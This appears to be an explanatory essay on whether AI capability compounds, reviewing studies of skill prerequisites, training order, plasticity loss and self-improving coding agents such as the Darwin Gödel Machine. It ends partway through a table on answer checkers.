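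Code turned out to be unusually easy for AI to learn, because people had published enormous amounts of it and a computer can run a program and check the result in seconds. An AI driving a truck has to cope with the physical world and can kill someone. The mistake removes one of Hall's reasons for expecting a slow takeoff. He expected AI to be used at first for work that did nothing to speed up AI research, but it moved almost directly into programming, which does speed it up.

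### Can copies of one system form a society?

A company that trains one AI system able to do research can create its own research community by running thousands of copies, as many as its computers allow, and having them share their results. Hall anticipated this when he wrote that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community. If he was right, the fourth view gives builders no reason to be less careful, because the society that becomes more intelligent could exist inside one company's data centres.

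Copies have some advantages over people. An AI system can pass on its whole state exactly, whereas a new scientist spends twenty years imperfectly learning what older ones already know. In Henrich's model, exact copying reduces the loss from poor copying, *a*, to zero, so even a very small group improves as long as its members vary.

But identical copies may hardly vary. If b is zero too, the change in skill is zero however many copies there are. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, raises this problem when he asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He writes that today's agents are many instances of the same training, and that a loop that feeds on its own output without fresh variety is like a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker. Human groups face a milder version of the problem. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes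 simulations in which connecting everyone to everyone else protected knowledge from being lost but wiped out diversity, while splitting people into isolated groups preserved diversity but made knowledge easier to lose. Hunter-gatherers seem to have done well with a level of connection between these extremes.

A company can probably create some of the missing variety. It could train its researchers on different data, give them different instructions, or have teams of them work separately for a while before comparing findings. Salvaggio agrees that the task is not impossible. Nobody yet seems to know how much variety such methods produce, and systems with the same training might still share the same blind spots even if their instructions differ.

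Variety is useful only if somebody can recognise the better ideas. A test often settles this for code, but research is much harder to judge. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between what AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They and Salvaggio both describe an experiment in which AI agents tackled questions from unpublished papers by human researchers. The agents handled the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they should start again. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected them. This evidence is about agents in mid-2026 and could soon be out of date.

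The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a mixed community of people and machines. The pace of Anthropic's benchmark gains recently roughly doubled, and METR attributed about 80 percent of that speed-up, with substantial uncertainty, to help from AI. Salvaggio objects that the benchmarks favour problems with checkable answers, and that Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published report. Even so, the finding suggests that the people and machines within one company can already form enough of a research community to speed up its work noticeably, while the people still supply much of the variety and judgment.

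Builders could measure how much the copies add in the way Reindl and colleagues tested the children. One group of AI researchers would share all its findings, while in another group of the same size and computing power, each would work alone. If the sharing group achieved no more than the best researcher working alone, the copies would be a workforce but not yet a society. If its lead grew with each round, the copies would have become Hall's community.

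## Does each capability depend on earlier ones?

Nearly everyone in this debate thinks AI capability builds on what came before, but people who call it "cumulative" may mean any of four things. Accumulation means that a girl who learns addition and then multiplication can still add afterwards. If addition is a prerequisite, she could not have learned multiplication without it. Path dependence means that a classmate who has the same lessons in a different order may end up worse at arithmetic, however long he practises. Inheritance means that her younger brother can learn faster by using her notes, which is how human culture keeps earlier knowledge and builds on it.

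| Sense | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | New skills add to old ones | Teach a new skill, then retest the old ones |
| Prerequisites | A system cannot learn B before A | Withhold A and try to teach B |
| Path dependence | The order of lessons changes the end result | Give identical systems the same lessons in different orders |
| Inheritance | Each generation of AI builds on the last | Withhold something the last generation produced and see how much worse the next one is |

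Each possibility poses a different risk for builders. If skills don't accumulate, an improvement may destroy an earlier one. If skills have hidden prerequisites, a system can stall, as AM did, because it lacks something no test measures. If the order of learning matters, later training may not repair an early mistake. And if generations inherit from each other, one system's mistake can persist in its successors.

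### New skills can damage old ones

Neural networks often lose old skills while learning new ones. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. A network's overall score can rise even as it gets worse at some tasks. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a network with only about 50,000 weights to work out a numerical rule from examples in its input. Late in training, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

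Builders can deal with this without a theory of growth by rerunning their old tests after every change, with some unusual inputs included. But they have to know which abilities are worth testing, and a general-purpose system has far more than anyone will test.

Researchers could find out how serious forgetting is by training several copies of a model on the same new skill, mixing a different share of the old training data into each copy's training, and then retesting a wide range of old skills. If a small share of old data protected nearly all of those skills, preventing forgetting would be routine.

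### Piaget's stages

The best-known theory of prerequisites comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children's thinking develops through four stages in a fixed order. Infants learn through their senses and movements until about age 2. Children then learn to use words and symbols, begin to reason logically about concrete things at about 7, and can reason about abstractions from about 11. Later psychologists kept the general direction but dropped the sharp divisions between stages. According to *Evidence for an inhibitory-control theory of the reasoning brain*, Piaget underestimated infants, who already have some grasp of logic, and overestimated adults, who make systematic errors on very simple logical problems. In the newer view, simple and sophisticated strategies overlap and compete at every age. Piaget also noticed that a child who can solve one problem may fail another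 with the same logic. So even with a roughly correct list of stages, a teacher can't tell what a particular child can do.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a system needs ten subskills to complete a task. If each subskill works 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, the system succeeds 35 percent of the time (0.9^10). If each works 99 percent of the time, it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

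| Reliability of each subskill | Success at the whole task | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 6% |
| 70% | 3% | 84% |
| 80% | 11% | over 99% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99% |

Someone who measured only the whole task would see almost no change while the subskills improved steadily from 50 to 70 percent, and then a rapid rise as they kept improving. The effect is weaker if the subskills tend to fail on the same questions. If all ten always failed together, the whole task would succeed exactly as often as each subskill. Researchers disagree about how many of the sudden jumps in language models' abilities can be explained this way.

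The last column matters for systems that learn from their own successes. When the subskills improve from 50 to 70 percent, the score on the whole task is still only 3 percent, but a system that makes 64 attempts will now probably succeed at least once. That gives it a success to learn from, so rapid learning can become possible while the score is still very low.

### Different models learn skills in a similar order

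In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for an order in which language models develop capabilities during pretraining, the long first stage of training when a model learns to predict text. They used models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, and tested about 20 saved copies of each from different points in its training. Of their 91 small tasks, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running". The other 38, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", combined simple tasks.

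Models first reached a fixed accuracy on different tasks in a very similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the correlation between their orders averaged 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Copying text came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. But the agreement fell substantially when the researchers instead measured when each model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

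In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases a model learned the combined task before one of the parts, and in 3 before both. The other 22 cases would not have occurred if the parts were strict prerequisites and the tests measured them perfectly.

The researchers could also predict how a model's score on a combined task would rise during training without testing it on that task along the way. They compared the model's internal activity on the task with its activity on other tasks, and assumed that tasks with similar activity would have similar learning curves. The predictions accounted for roughly 70 to 80 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Their average error was 13.5 percentage points higher when the researchers used only simple tasks for comparison, so how a model learns the parts does not fully predict how it learns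 to combine them.

A shared order of learning skills could help builders notice when training is off schedule. It does not show that the later skills depend on the earlier ones. Most children walk before they read, but a child who cannot walk can still learn to read. Some skills may come first just because the training text contains more examples of them.

The stages that Hoogland and colleagues found need the same caution. In a small language model with about 3 million weights, they tracked how freely the weights could change without affecting performance, and divided training into stages at the pauses in that measure. During the first 900 steps, the model learned to predict each word from the one before it. By step 6,500 it had learned common phrases, and by step 17,000 it could continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. Parts of the mechanism for continuing patterns began to connect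 during the second stage, before the model's outputs showed any sign of this ability. Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that other networks go through the same stages.

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) changed what models were trained on instead of only observing them. They said skill A helped with skill B if a model needed no more data to learn B from an even mixture of A and B than from B alone. They called a set of skills ordered if some, but not all, of the possible links of this kind existed. For example, one model spent all its training on writing questions in Spanish. Another spent three-quarters of its training on related skills, such as writing questions in English and answering questions in Spanish, and finished with a 4.1 percent lower prediction error on writing Spanish questions.

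Some links between skills are surprising. A model learned to get the last digit of a sum right in 32 percent fewer steps when it also practised the tens digit, although nobody needs the tens to work out the last digit. The links also depended on how the researchers divided up the data. In one collection of instructions, almost every group of examples helped the model learn almost every other group, while in a collection of legal texts hardly any did. Chen and colleagues showed that a good order can greatly reduce the practice a model needs, but one skill can make another faster to learn without being required for it.

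### Having the parts is not enough

A more direct test is to withhold a component skill from a model and then try to teach it the larger capability that includes that skill. Several recent experiments do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes successful kinds of attempts more likely.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) used two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end. G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 40718 into 07184, and G then turns that into 37184. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave copies of three small models different lessons and then the same reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

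| Lessons beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17 | 0.1 → 23 | 0.5 → 40 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6 → 45 | 55 → 98 | 5 → 31 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75 → 99 | 96 → 99 | 19 → 87 |

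The three models that had learned F and G separately could do each almost perfectly, but they solved none of the 150 test problems, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning did not help two of them, because they had no successes to learn from. It did help the third, Google's Gemma. Qu later found that Gemma had been able to solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning, so a few lucky successes were apparently enough for it to start learning.

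Learning G separately still helped a great deal, but it wasn't a prerequisite. After 100 combined examples, models that already knew G went on to solve 31 to 98 percent of the problems, while models that didn't know G solved none. With 300 examples, even models that had never studied G separately began to improve. They used G correctly in some complete solutions but failed nearly every test of G by itself, so a test of the parts can miss a skill that a model has. This may also explain some of the exceptions that Liu, Sun and colleagues found.

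Two other experiments seem to conflict, but both are consistent with the idea that a model learns best by first learning separate skills and then practising how to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on separate skills often improved those skills but did not reliably carry over to tasks that combined them. Practice on combined tasks improved performance on those tasks and generally maintained or improved the separate skills too. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), about 18,000 examples of separate skills prepared a model well for reinforcement learning, while a comparable set of combined examples did not. The models in this second experiment then practised combined tasks, whereas the models trained on separate skills in the first experiment did not.

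Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 steps to solve. They then trained copies with reinforcement learning, varying the difficulty by changing how many steps the problems took. To distinguish new abilities from greater reliability, they counted the problems that a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts.

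Practice on problems with 7 to 10 steps made the model more reliable but added no new abilities. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which it could solve only occasionally, helped it solve even longer ones. Practice on problems too far beyond its abilities helped little. So what a model can learn next depends on what it can barely do now, and that changes as it learns.

Zhang and colleagues also found that leaving a small amount of material out of pretraining could block later learning. They taught models to solve problems in one setting, such as a zoo, and varied the share of pretraining data that contained the easiest problems from another setting, such as a school. When that share was 0.1 percent or less, reinforcement learning could not extend the models' skill to the second setting. At 1 percent it could, even for problems with 20 steps. A builder who didn't know that the pretraining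 data had too few of these problems might have blamed the reinforcement learning.

They also tried mid-training, an intermediate stage that continues pretraining on narrower data. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent on the hardest problems.

Before spending heavily on reinforcement learning, a builder therefore has to know whether the system ever succeeds at the target task, and if not, what is missing. Qu proposes three measurements:

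- Let the system make many attempts at the whole task.
- Test each part separately, with the rest of the work already done.
- Give the system the first steps of a correct solution and see how many it needs before it can finish.

These need no general theory of growth, but the second requires someone to know what the parts are. That is easy for F and G but very hard for something like scientific research. Qu also concedes that no one has yet shown that testing the parts improves predictions beyond what the first measurement gives.

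The decisive experiment would remove a natural skill from a large model's pretraining data and then give the model unlimited practice at a second skill that seems to depend on it. The first skill would be a true prerequisite if the model never learned the second, but would only have saved time if the model learned the second late. The hard part would be finding and removing every trace of a skill from trillions of words of text.

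### Habits that decide which model improves

Some prerequisites are general ways of working. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60 percent and Llama about 30.

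Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' written working:

- checking results
- giving up on an approach that isn't working
- setting intermediate goals
- working backwards from the target

Qwen already showed all four habits much more often than Llama. To find out whether this explained the gap, the researchers trained Llama on examples that contained the habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen, even when all the examples had wrong answers. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left its score at 30 to 35 percent, so the extra length alone did not help. Further pretraining on mathematical web pages, chosen and rewritten to bring out the habits, also let Llama catch up.

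This is stronger evidence than Lenat's account of why AM stalled. Both explanations came after the result, but Gandhi and colleagues then changed the supposed cause and saw the result change. In their experiments, two systems with nearly equal capability also differed greatly in their ability to learn. This difference was visible in the systems' written working but not in their starting scores.

After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and giving up on failed approaches but weakened the other two, even as the score rose. One of the weakened habits was working backwards, so the model might have become worse prepared for another task that depended on it.

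The evidence comes from small models and mostly from one game. Someone building an AI researcher would need to know which habits matter in research. Noticing that an experiment has failed is plausibly one of them. Researchers could test this with the same design, by taking models with equal scores, teaching the habit to half of them, and giving them all the same research training.

### Does the order of lessons leave a permanent mark?

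Kittens that cannot see through one eye early in life may never see normally with it. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in neural networks. They trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs that were blurred at first, then gave it 160 more passes through sharp versions. If the blur lasted more than 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of a network trained only on sharp images.

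Other kinds of bad data did less harm. Turning the pictures upside down had no lasting effect. Replacing them with random noise hurt less than blurring them, even though noise contains no useful information. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network wrongly learned from the blurred pictures that images have no fine detail.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the lasting damage from early training on blurred images. Builders often make the weight changes smaller as training goes on, so by the time the blur ended, the network could change only slowly. When Pawlak reset the changes to their original size, the damage almost disappeared. Shrinking changes cannot be the whole explanation, since Achille and colleagues had also found lasting damage when the size stayed constant. But Pawlak's result suggests that some apparently permanent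 damage comes from a fault in the training method.

The repair worked less well when Pawlak blurred only certain kinds of object. Overall accuracy stayed high, but the network kept confusing those kinds with others. A builder who looked only at overall accuracy might not notice the problem.

Order seems to matter in language models too. Builders often save specialised data for fine-tuning, a final stage that adapts a model to a particular use. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that mixing some of this data into pretraining works better, and cites other work finding that unsafe behaviour is harder to remove if a model learned it in pretraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that the best proportion of computer code depended on when in pretraining it was introduced, and that models seemed less able to adapt to a large proportion late in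 training. The gains from early data could still fade, however. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) points out that a previous study of early instruction data did not check whether the gains would survive intensive training in reasoning.

The best evidence against path dependence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on different amounts of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 sets of tests, whatever their size. On four of the harder sets, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. A small model trained on more text could reach the same abilities as a large one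 trained on less.

If this were true of all models, builders could largely ignore a model's history and look at a single number. But Du and colleagues varied the amount of training text and kept its mixture the same, so they did not test different training orders. The mixture matters. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that training data strongly affect how loss on one kind of text relates to loss on another, while a model's size and design matter little. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that even models with the same design and loss can differ on later tasks.

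Loss is also a poor measure of how well a model can learn. According to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), longer pretraining can make a model harder to adapt, even though it usually continues to lower the loss. So two models with equal loss and equal scores might still differ in how well they learn something new.

A builder needs to know which early choices would be expensive to reverse. To find out, researchers could divide one body of data into parts and train many copies of a large model on the same parts in different orders. They would then compare the copies' scores and how quickly each learned a new subject. If the copies were similar on both measures, builders could stop worrying about order.

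### Networks that slowly stop learning

A network can also get worse at learning just by learning for a long time, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023) describes a network that learned thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the same as the simplest kind of network. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports the same decline across a wide range of networks and learning methods.

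In the 2023 work, resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units after each example seemed to keep the network able to learn indefinitely. Builders could slow the decline without fully understanding it, but they had to notice it first, and most tests measure what a network knows rather than how well it still learns.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights. The researchers trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and discarded it.

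At first, most of the models got better at learning Vietnamese because training on other languages helped, but later they got worse. The decline began after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in one with 83 million weights. Larger models took longer to decline, but the delay grew more slowly than model size, so the researchers doubt that size alone will prevent the problem. Models trained on all the languages together also declined, so abrupt switches between languages were not the only cause.

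This matters most to someone who wants one system to keep learning for years. Its capability could rise while its learning ability fell, until further training achieved very little. The Vietnamese test is a good way to watch for this, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues have begun to use a model's size to forecast when the decline will start. It is not yet known whether their forecast holds for the much larger models that companies use. Repeating the test at regular intervals while training such a model would answer this.

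### What one generation passes to the next

Companies can avoid loss of plasticity by training a new model from random weights, and they often do. None of the previous model's skills carry over directly, so the new model has to learn to copy text, spell and add again. The builders do reuse training data, code, tests and methods, including what they learned from failed experiments.

Training each new model from scratch counts against the view of AI as a single mind that grows up by adding new skills to those it already has. It fits the view that the research community as a whole becomes more capable. It also weakens one argument for developing a theory first, because a company that discards the old weights also discards any damage in them.

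Builders who keep the old weights save computation but may get a less accurate network. Pawlak trained a network on 1,000 pictures before giving it the full set of 50,000, and it ended up less accurate than one trained on the full set from the start. Resetting the size of the weight changes removed this gap.

Models can also pick up habits from each other through text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples that gave Llama its useful new habits, though the two models came from different companies and shared no weights. The habits transferred even when the examples had wrong answers, and bad habits could presumably spread the same way. Liu and colleagues' survey of self-improving systems describes methods that pass skills on more deliberately. In one, called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter selects the useful examples, and the model trains on those.

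They also distinguish lasting improvements from temporary ones. When a model corrects a mistake in its answer, it improves only that answer unless the correction also changes something that later tasks will use, such as the weights, the memory or the tools. By this standard, much of what AI systems work out each day is lost.

A builder has to know what each system passes on to the next. An experiment could build the same successor several times with equal computation. One version would start from the old model's weights, another would train on text the old model wrote, another would use training methods the old model invented, and a control would have none of these. If the control did almost as well as the others, each generation would depend little on the last, and its gains would have to come from more computation or from people's work. If the methods made the biggest difference, builders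 would have to check those most carefully. A flaw in the old weights disappears when a company trains a new model from scratch, but a flaw in how it tests models remains until someone notices, and until then the company will choose new models partly because they do well on a bad test.

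## Does a more capable system become better at improving itself?

A company can carry the same methods of improvement from one generation of AI to the next, or it can let each generation improve the methods too. Liu and colleagues describe any single round of improvement with one equation:

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

X is the thing that changes, such as a model's weights or its scaffold, and k is the round number. Φ is the feedback on how X performed, and I is the improver. The improver uses the current version and that feedback to produce the next version.

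A fixed improver I stays the same in every round while the system X that it improves gets better. A team that revises a coding agent every month in the same way is a fixed improver, however good the agent becomes. The loop becomes recursive when X includes the improver. Scores can rise for many rounds in either case, so Liu and colleagues recommend comparing old and new improvers under controlled conditions, as Han and colleagues proposed for robots.

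Coding agents are the natural place to look for recursive self-improvement, because an agent's scaffold is a program. An agent that gets better at editing programs might also get better at editing its own scaffold. In most experiments so far, the agent can change only its scaffold, not the underlying model's weights.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with an improver, a program only a few lines long that asked a language model for several better versions of a given program, scored each one and returned the best. They then ran the improver on its own code. They scored each new improver by the quality of its solutions to a test problem, which was to find a hidden rule about strings of ten binary digits from examples, some of them mislabeled.

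Average accuracy rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Only 3 of 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained 3 percent or more. GPT-3.5 often had sensible ideas, such as evolving a population of programs, but implemented them badly. One of its changes replaced text at random on a small share of lines. This did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver, much as blind edits had ruined Eurisko's longer heuristics.

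Before any self-improvement, GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4, 65 percent to 61. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's more elaborate solutions, which tended to run out of time. A builder who chose between the two models by their initial scores would have picked GPT-3.5, whose score then fell with self-improvement.

One improver that GPT-4 had developed on this problem also beat the original on five others, though the gains varied widely. The score rose from 21 to 75 percent on a puzzle about satisfying a list of logical conditions, but only from 21 to 22 percent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations. Zelikman and colleagues add that an improver that does better on such problems won't necessarily be better at improving its own code.

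The Darwin Gödel Machine applied the idea to a full coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped the original Gödel machine's demand for proof and tested each change on coding tasks instead. They started with one simple agent that could run commands and edit files, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each round had four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but even weak agents have some chance.
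2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The researchers ran 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects that uses hidden tests to check whether an agent's fix works. A second test, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. The starting agent solved 20 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and 14 percent of a small set of Polyglot tasks. The researchers also ran restricted versions to see what mattered.

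| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress, because after one bad change, a damaged agent had to make the next change. The full system could recover from bad changes. Two of the versions leading to its best SWE-bench agent scored below their parents, the kind of detour Stanley and Lehman would expect.

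The third row of the table is the most relevant here because the first agent made every change, so the improver stayed fixed. That system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, nearly two-thirds of the full system's 30-point gain. Letting the improver change seems to have added the other 11 points. It also raised the share of new agents that could still edit code from 33 to 51 percent, which is more direct evidence that the improver got better. But the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the restricted version, so the extra spending may explain part of its lead.

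The improvements did not always carry over to other models. The scaffold developed on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there from 19 to 59.5 percent, but the one developed on Polyglot added only about one point when the researchers gave it to two other models. Some of the apparent improvement in the agent may come from a better fit between the scaffold and one particular model, much as AM benefited from the fit between Lisp and elementary mathematics.

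### When the lower scorer is the better parent

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. A similar system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), relies more heavily on this assumption. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), SICA always uses its best agent to make the next change.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which appeared in October 2025, tested the assumption. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, borrowed the idea of a clade from biology, where it means an ancestor together with all its descendants. They wanted to know how good the best agent in each clade would eventually become. Nobody can observe that in advance, so they estimate it from the tests that the clade's members have taken so far:

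estimate for an agent = tests passed by its whole clade ÷ tests taken by its whole clade

Suppose agents A and B have each produced two children, and all six agents have taken 60 tests.

| | Own tests passed | First child | Second child | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 (50%) | 24 | 21 | 75 of 180 (42%) |
| Agent B | 24 (40%) | 33 | 36 | 93 of 180 (52%) |

B looks like the better parent, because its children are better than it is, while A's children are worse than A. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B to make the next change, whereas a builder who goes by present scores would choose A, which solves 50 percent of the tasks to B's 40. The Huxley-Gödel Machine still gives A some chance, especially early on, because with only 180 tests, A's children may have scored poorly by chance.

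After the runs were complete, Wang and colleagues checked how closely each system's measure correlated with the best score that an agent's descendants reached. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Measure | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Present score, in SICA | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Present score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

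More capable agents tended to have better descendants, but the relationship was weak. Based on the squared correlations, present scores accounted for about 8 to 20 percent of the variation in descendants' quality. The clade estimate predicted this much better in these figures, which give more weight to agents with more tests. When every agent counted equally, its lead on SWE-bench shrank to a correlation of 0.51, against 0.44 for present scores.

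Choosing parents this way also produced somewhat better agents. All three systems started at 40 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, and each was allowed 800 test attempts. SICA reached 50.0 percent (30 tasks), the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3 percent (32) and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 56.7 percent (34). Those gaps are only two tasks each, and SICA ran into repeated errors before it had used half its attempts. The systems finished in the same order on Polyglot. The difference in computing time is more convincing, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed less than half as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench and about a seventh as much on Polyglot.

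A drawback of the clade estimate is that builders have to produce and test descendants before they can judge the ancestor. When A and B had no children, their own scores were the only evidence. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) tries to make better use of the evidence already in the archive by comparing results across tasks and family lines to decide what to change.

Some later systems have much higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that solves 78.3 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in a set of the same size. That system uses a different underlying model, so its score doesn't show that its method of improvement is better. Showing that would require comparing the methods from the same starting point.

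### Improvers that edit themselves

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to change, and the agents could not edit it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that this procedure suits little besides coding. An agent that gets better at writing poetry, for example, may not get any better at editing its own code. They therefore put two agents into one program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself. The rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stay fixed.

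The new design did no better on coding than the old one, the Darwin Gödel Machine. It rose from 14 to 34 percent on the small Polyglot set, where the old design had risen from 14 to 38. It did help with other tasks, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The best agents scored 71 percent on that task, while a version that could not change its meta agent stayed at 0.

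The researchers then tested the ability to improve separately from capability. They moved programs that had developed on paper review and robot training to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each program's meta agent and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent. In some trials, they moved only one of the two agents and used an untrained version of the other.

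| What they moved to the new task | Gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The task agent | 10 points |
| The meta agent | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the better improver rather than the better worker. The meta agents had learned to keep a record of scores and a memory of past lessons. One entry was a note that version 55 judged papers accurately but rejected too many. Another was a warning that a later correction had gone too far, making the agent accept 94 percent of papers.

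The 62 points overstate the difference somewhat. The untrained task agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing that. Experience from other tasks also mattered much less in a longer test. When the programs could keep editing their own meta agents for 200 rounds, those with such experience reached 64 percent and those without it 61, a difference that could easily be chance. The programs without it had apparently developed good ways of improving on their own. There may also have been little room for further improvement, since a human-designed grader scored 67.

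Another system, AIDE², produced an agent that was better at research but not measurably better at improving research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent runs experiments to raise a score, such as the accuracy of a small model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and keeps the rewrite if results on hidden data improve.

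In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The research agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by the company's own research agent, which people had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the company's agent on four outside benchmarks, one of them in weather forecasting, which the system had never practised.

During this run, the company's agent did all the rewriting, so the improver stayed fixed. The researchers then put one of the discovered agents in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the company's agent in three runs of 50 steps each, from the same starting point. Liu and colleagues report final scores of about 0.780 and 0.782, but there were too few runs to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

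*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a lasting advantage. Its system can create training data from its own experience, edit its scaffold or retrain its weights. A scheduler decides which to do next, and another layer revises the scheduler's rules after each long stretch of work, or term. The same model fills every role, so no stronger model is helping it. According to Liu and colleagues, the system gained 7.2 points in its second term with a revised improver and 4.9 without the revision. Over five terms, it gained 26.2 points with revision and 20.7 without. The budgets were equal except for the extra resources used to revise the improver.

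A system's ability to improve itself can rise with its capability, but sometimes it doesn't, or rises too little to measure. The underlying model may matter more than any of these changes to the scaffold, since the same simple loop worked with GPT-4 and failed with GPT-3.5.

### Checking answers and producing them

A system that trains on its own outputs must also tell its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. If it trains on all 100 answers, there is no reason to expect it to improve. If a perfect checker picks out the 30 right answers, the model can learn from those alone. Real checkers are better than no checker, but they make mistakes.

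| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 100% |
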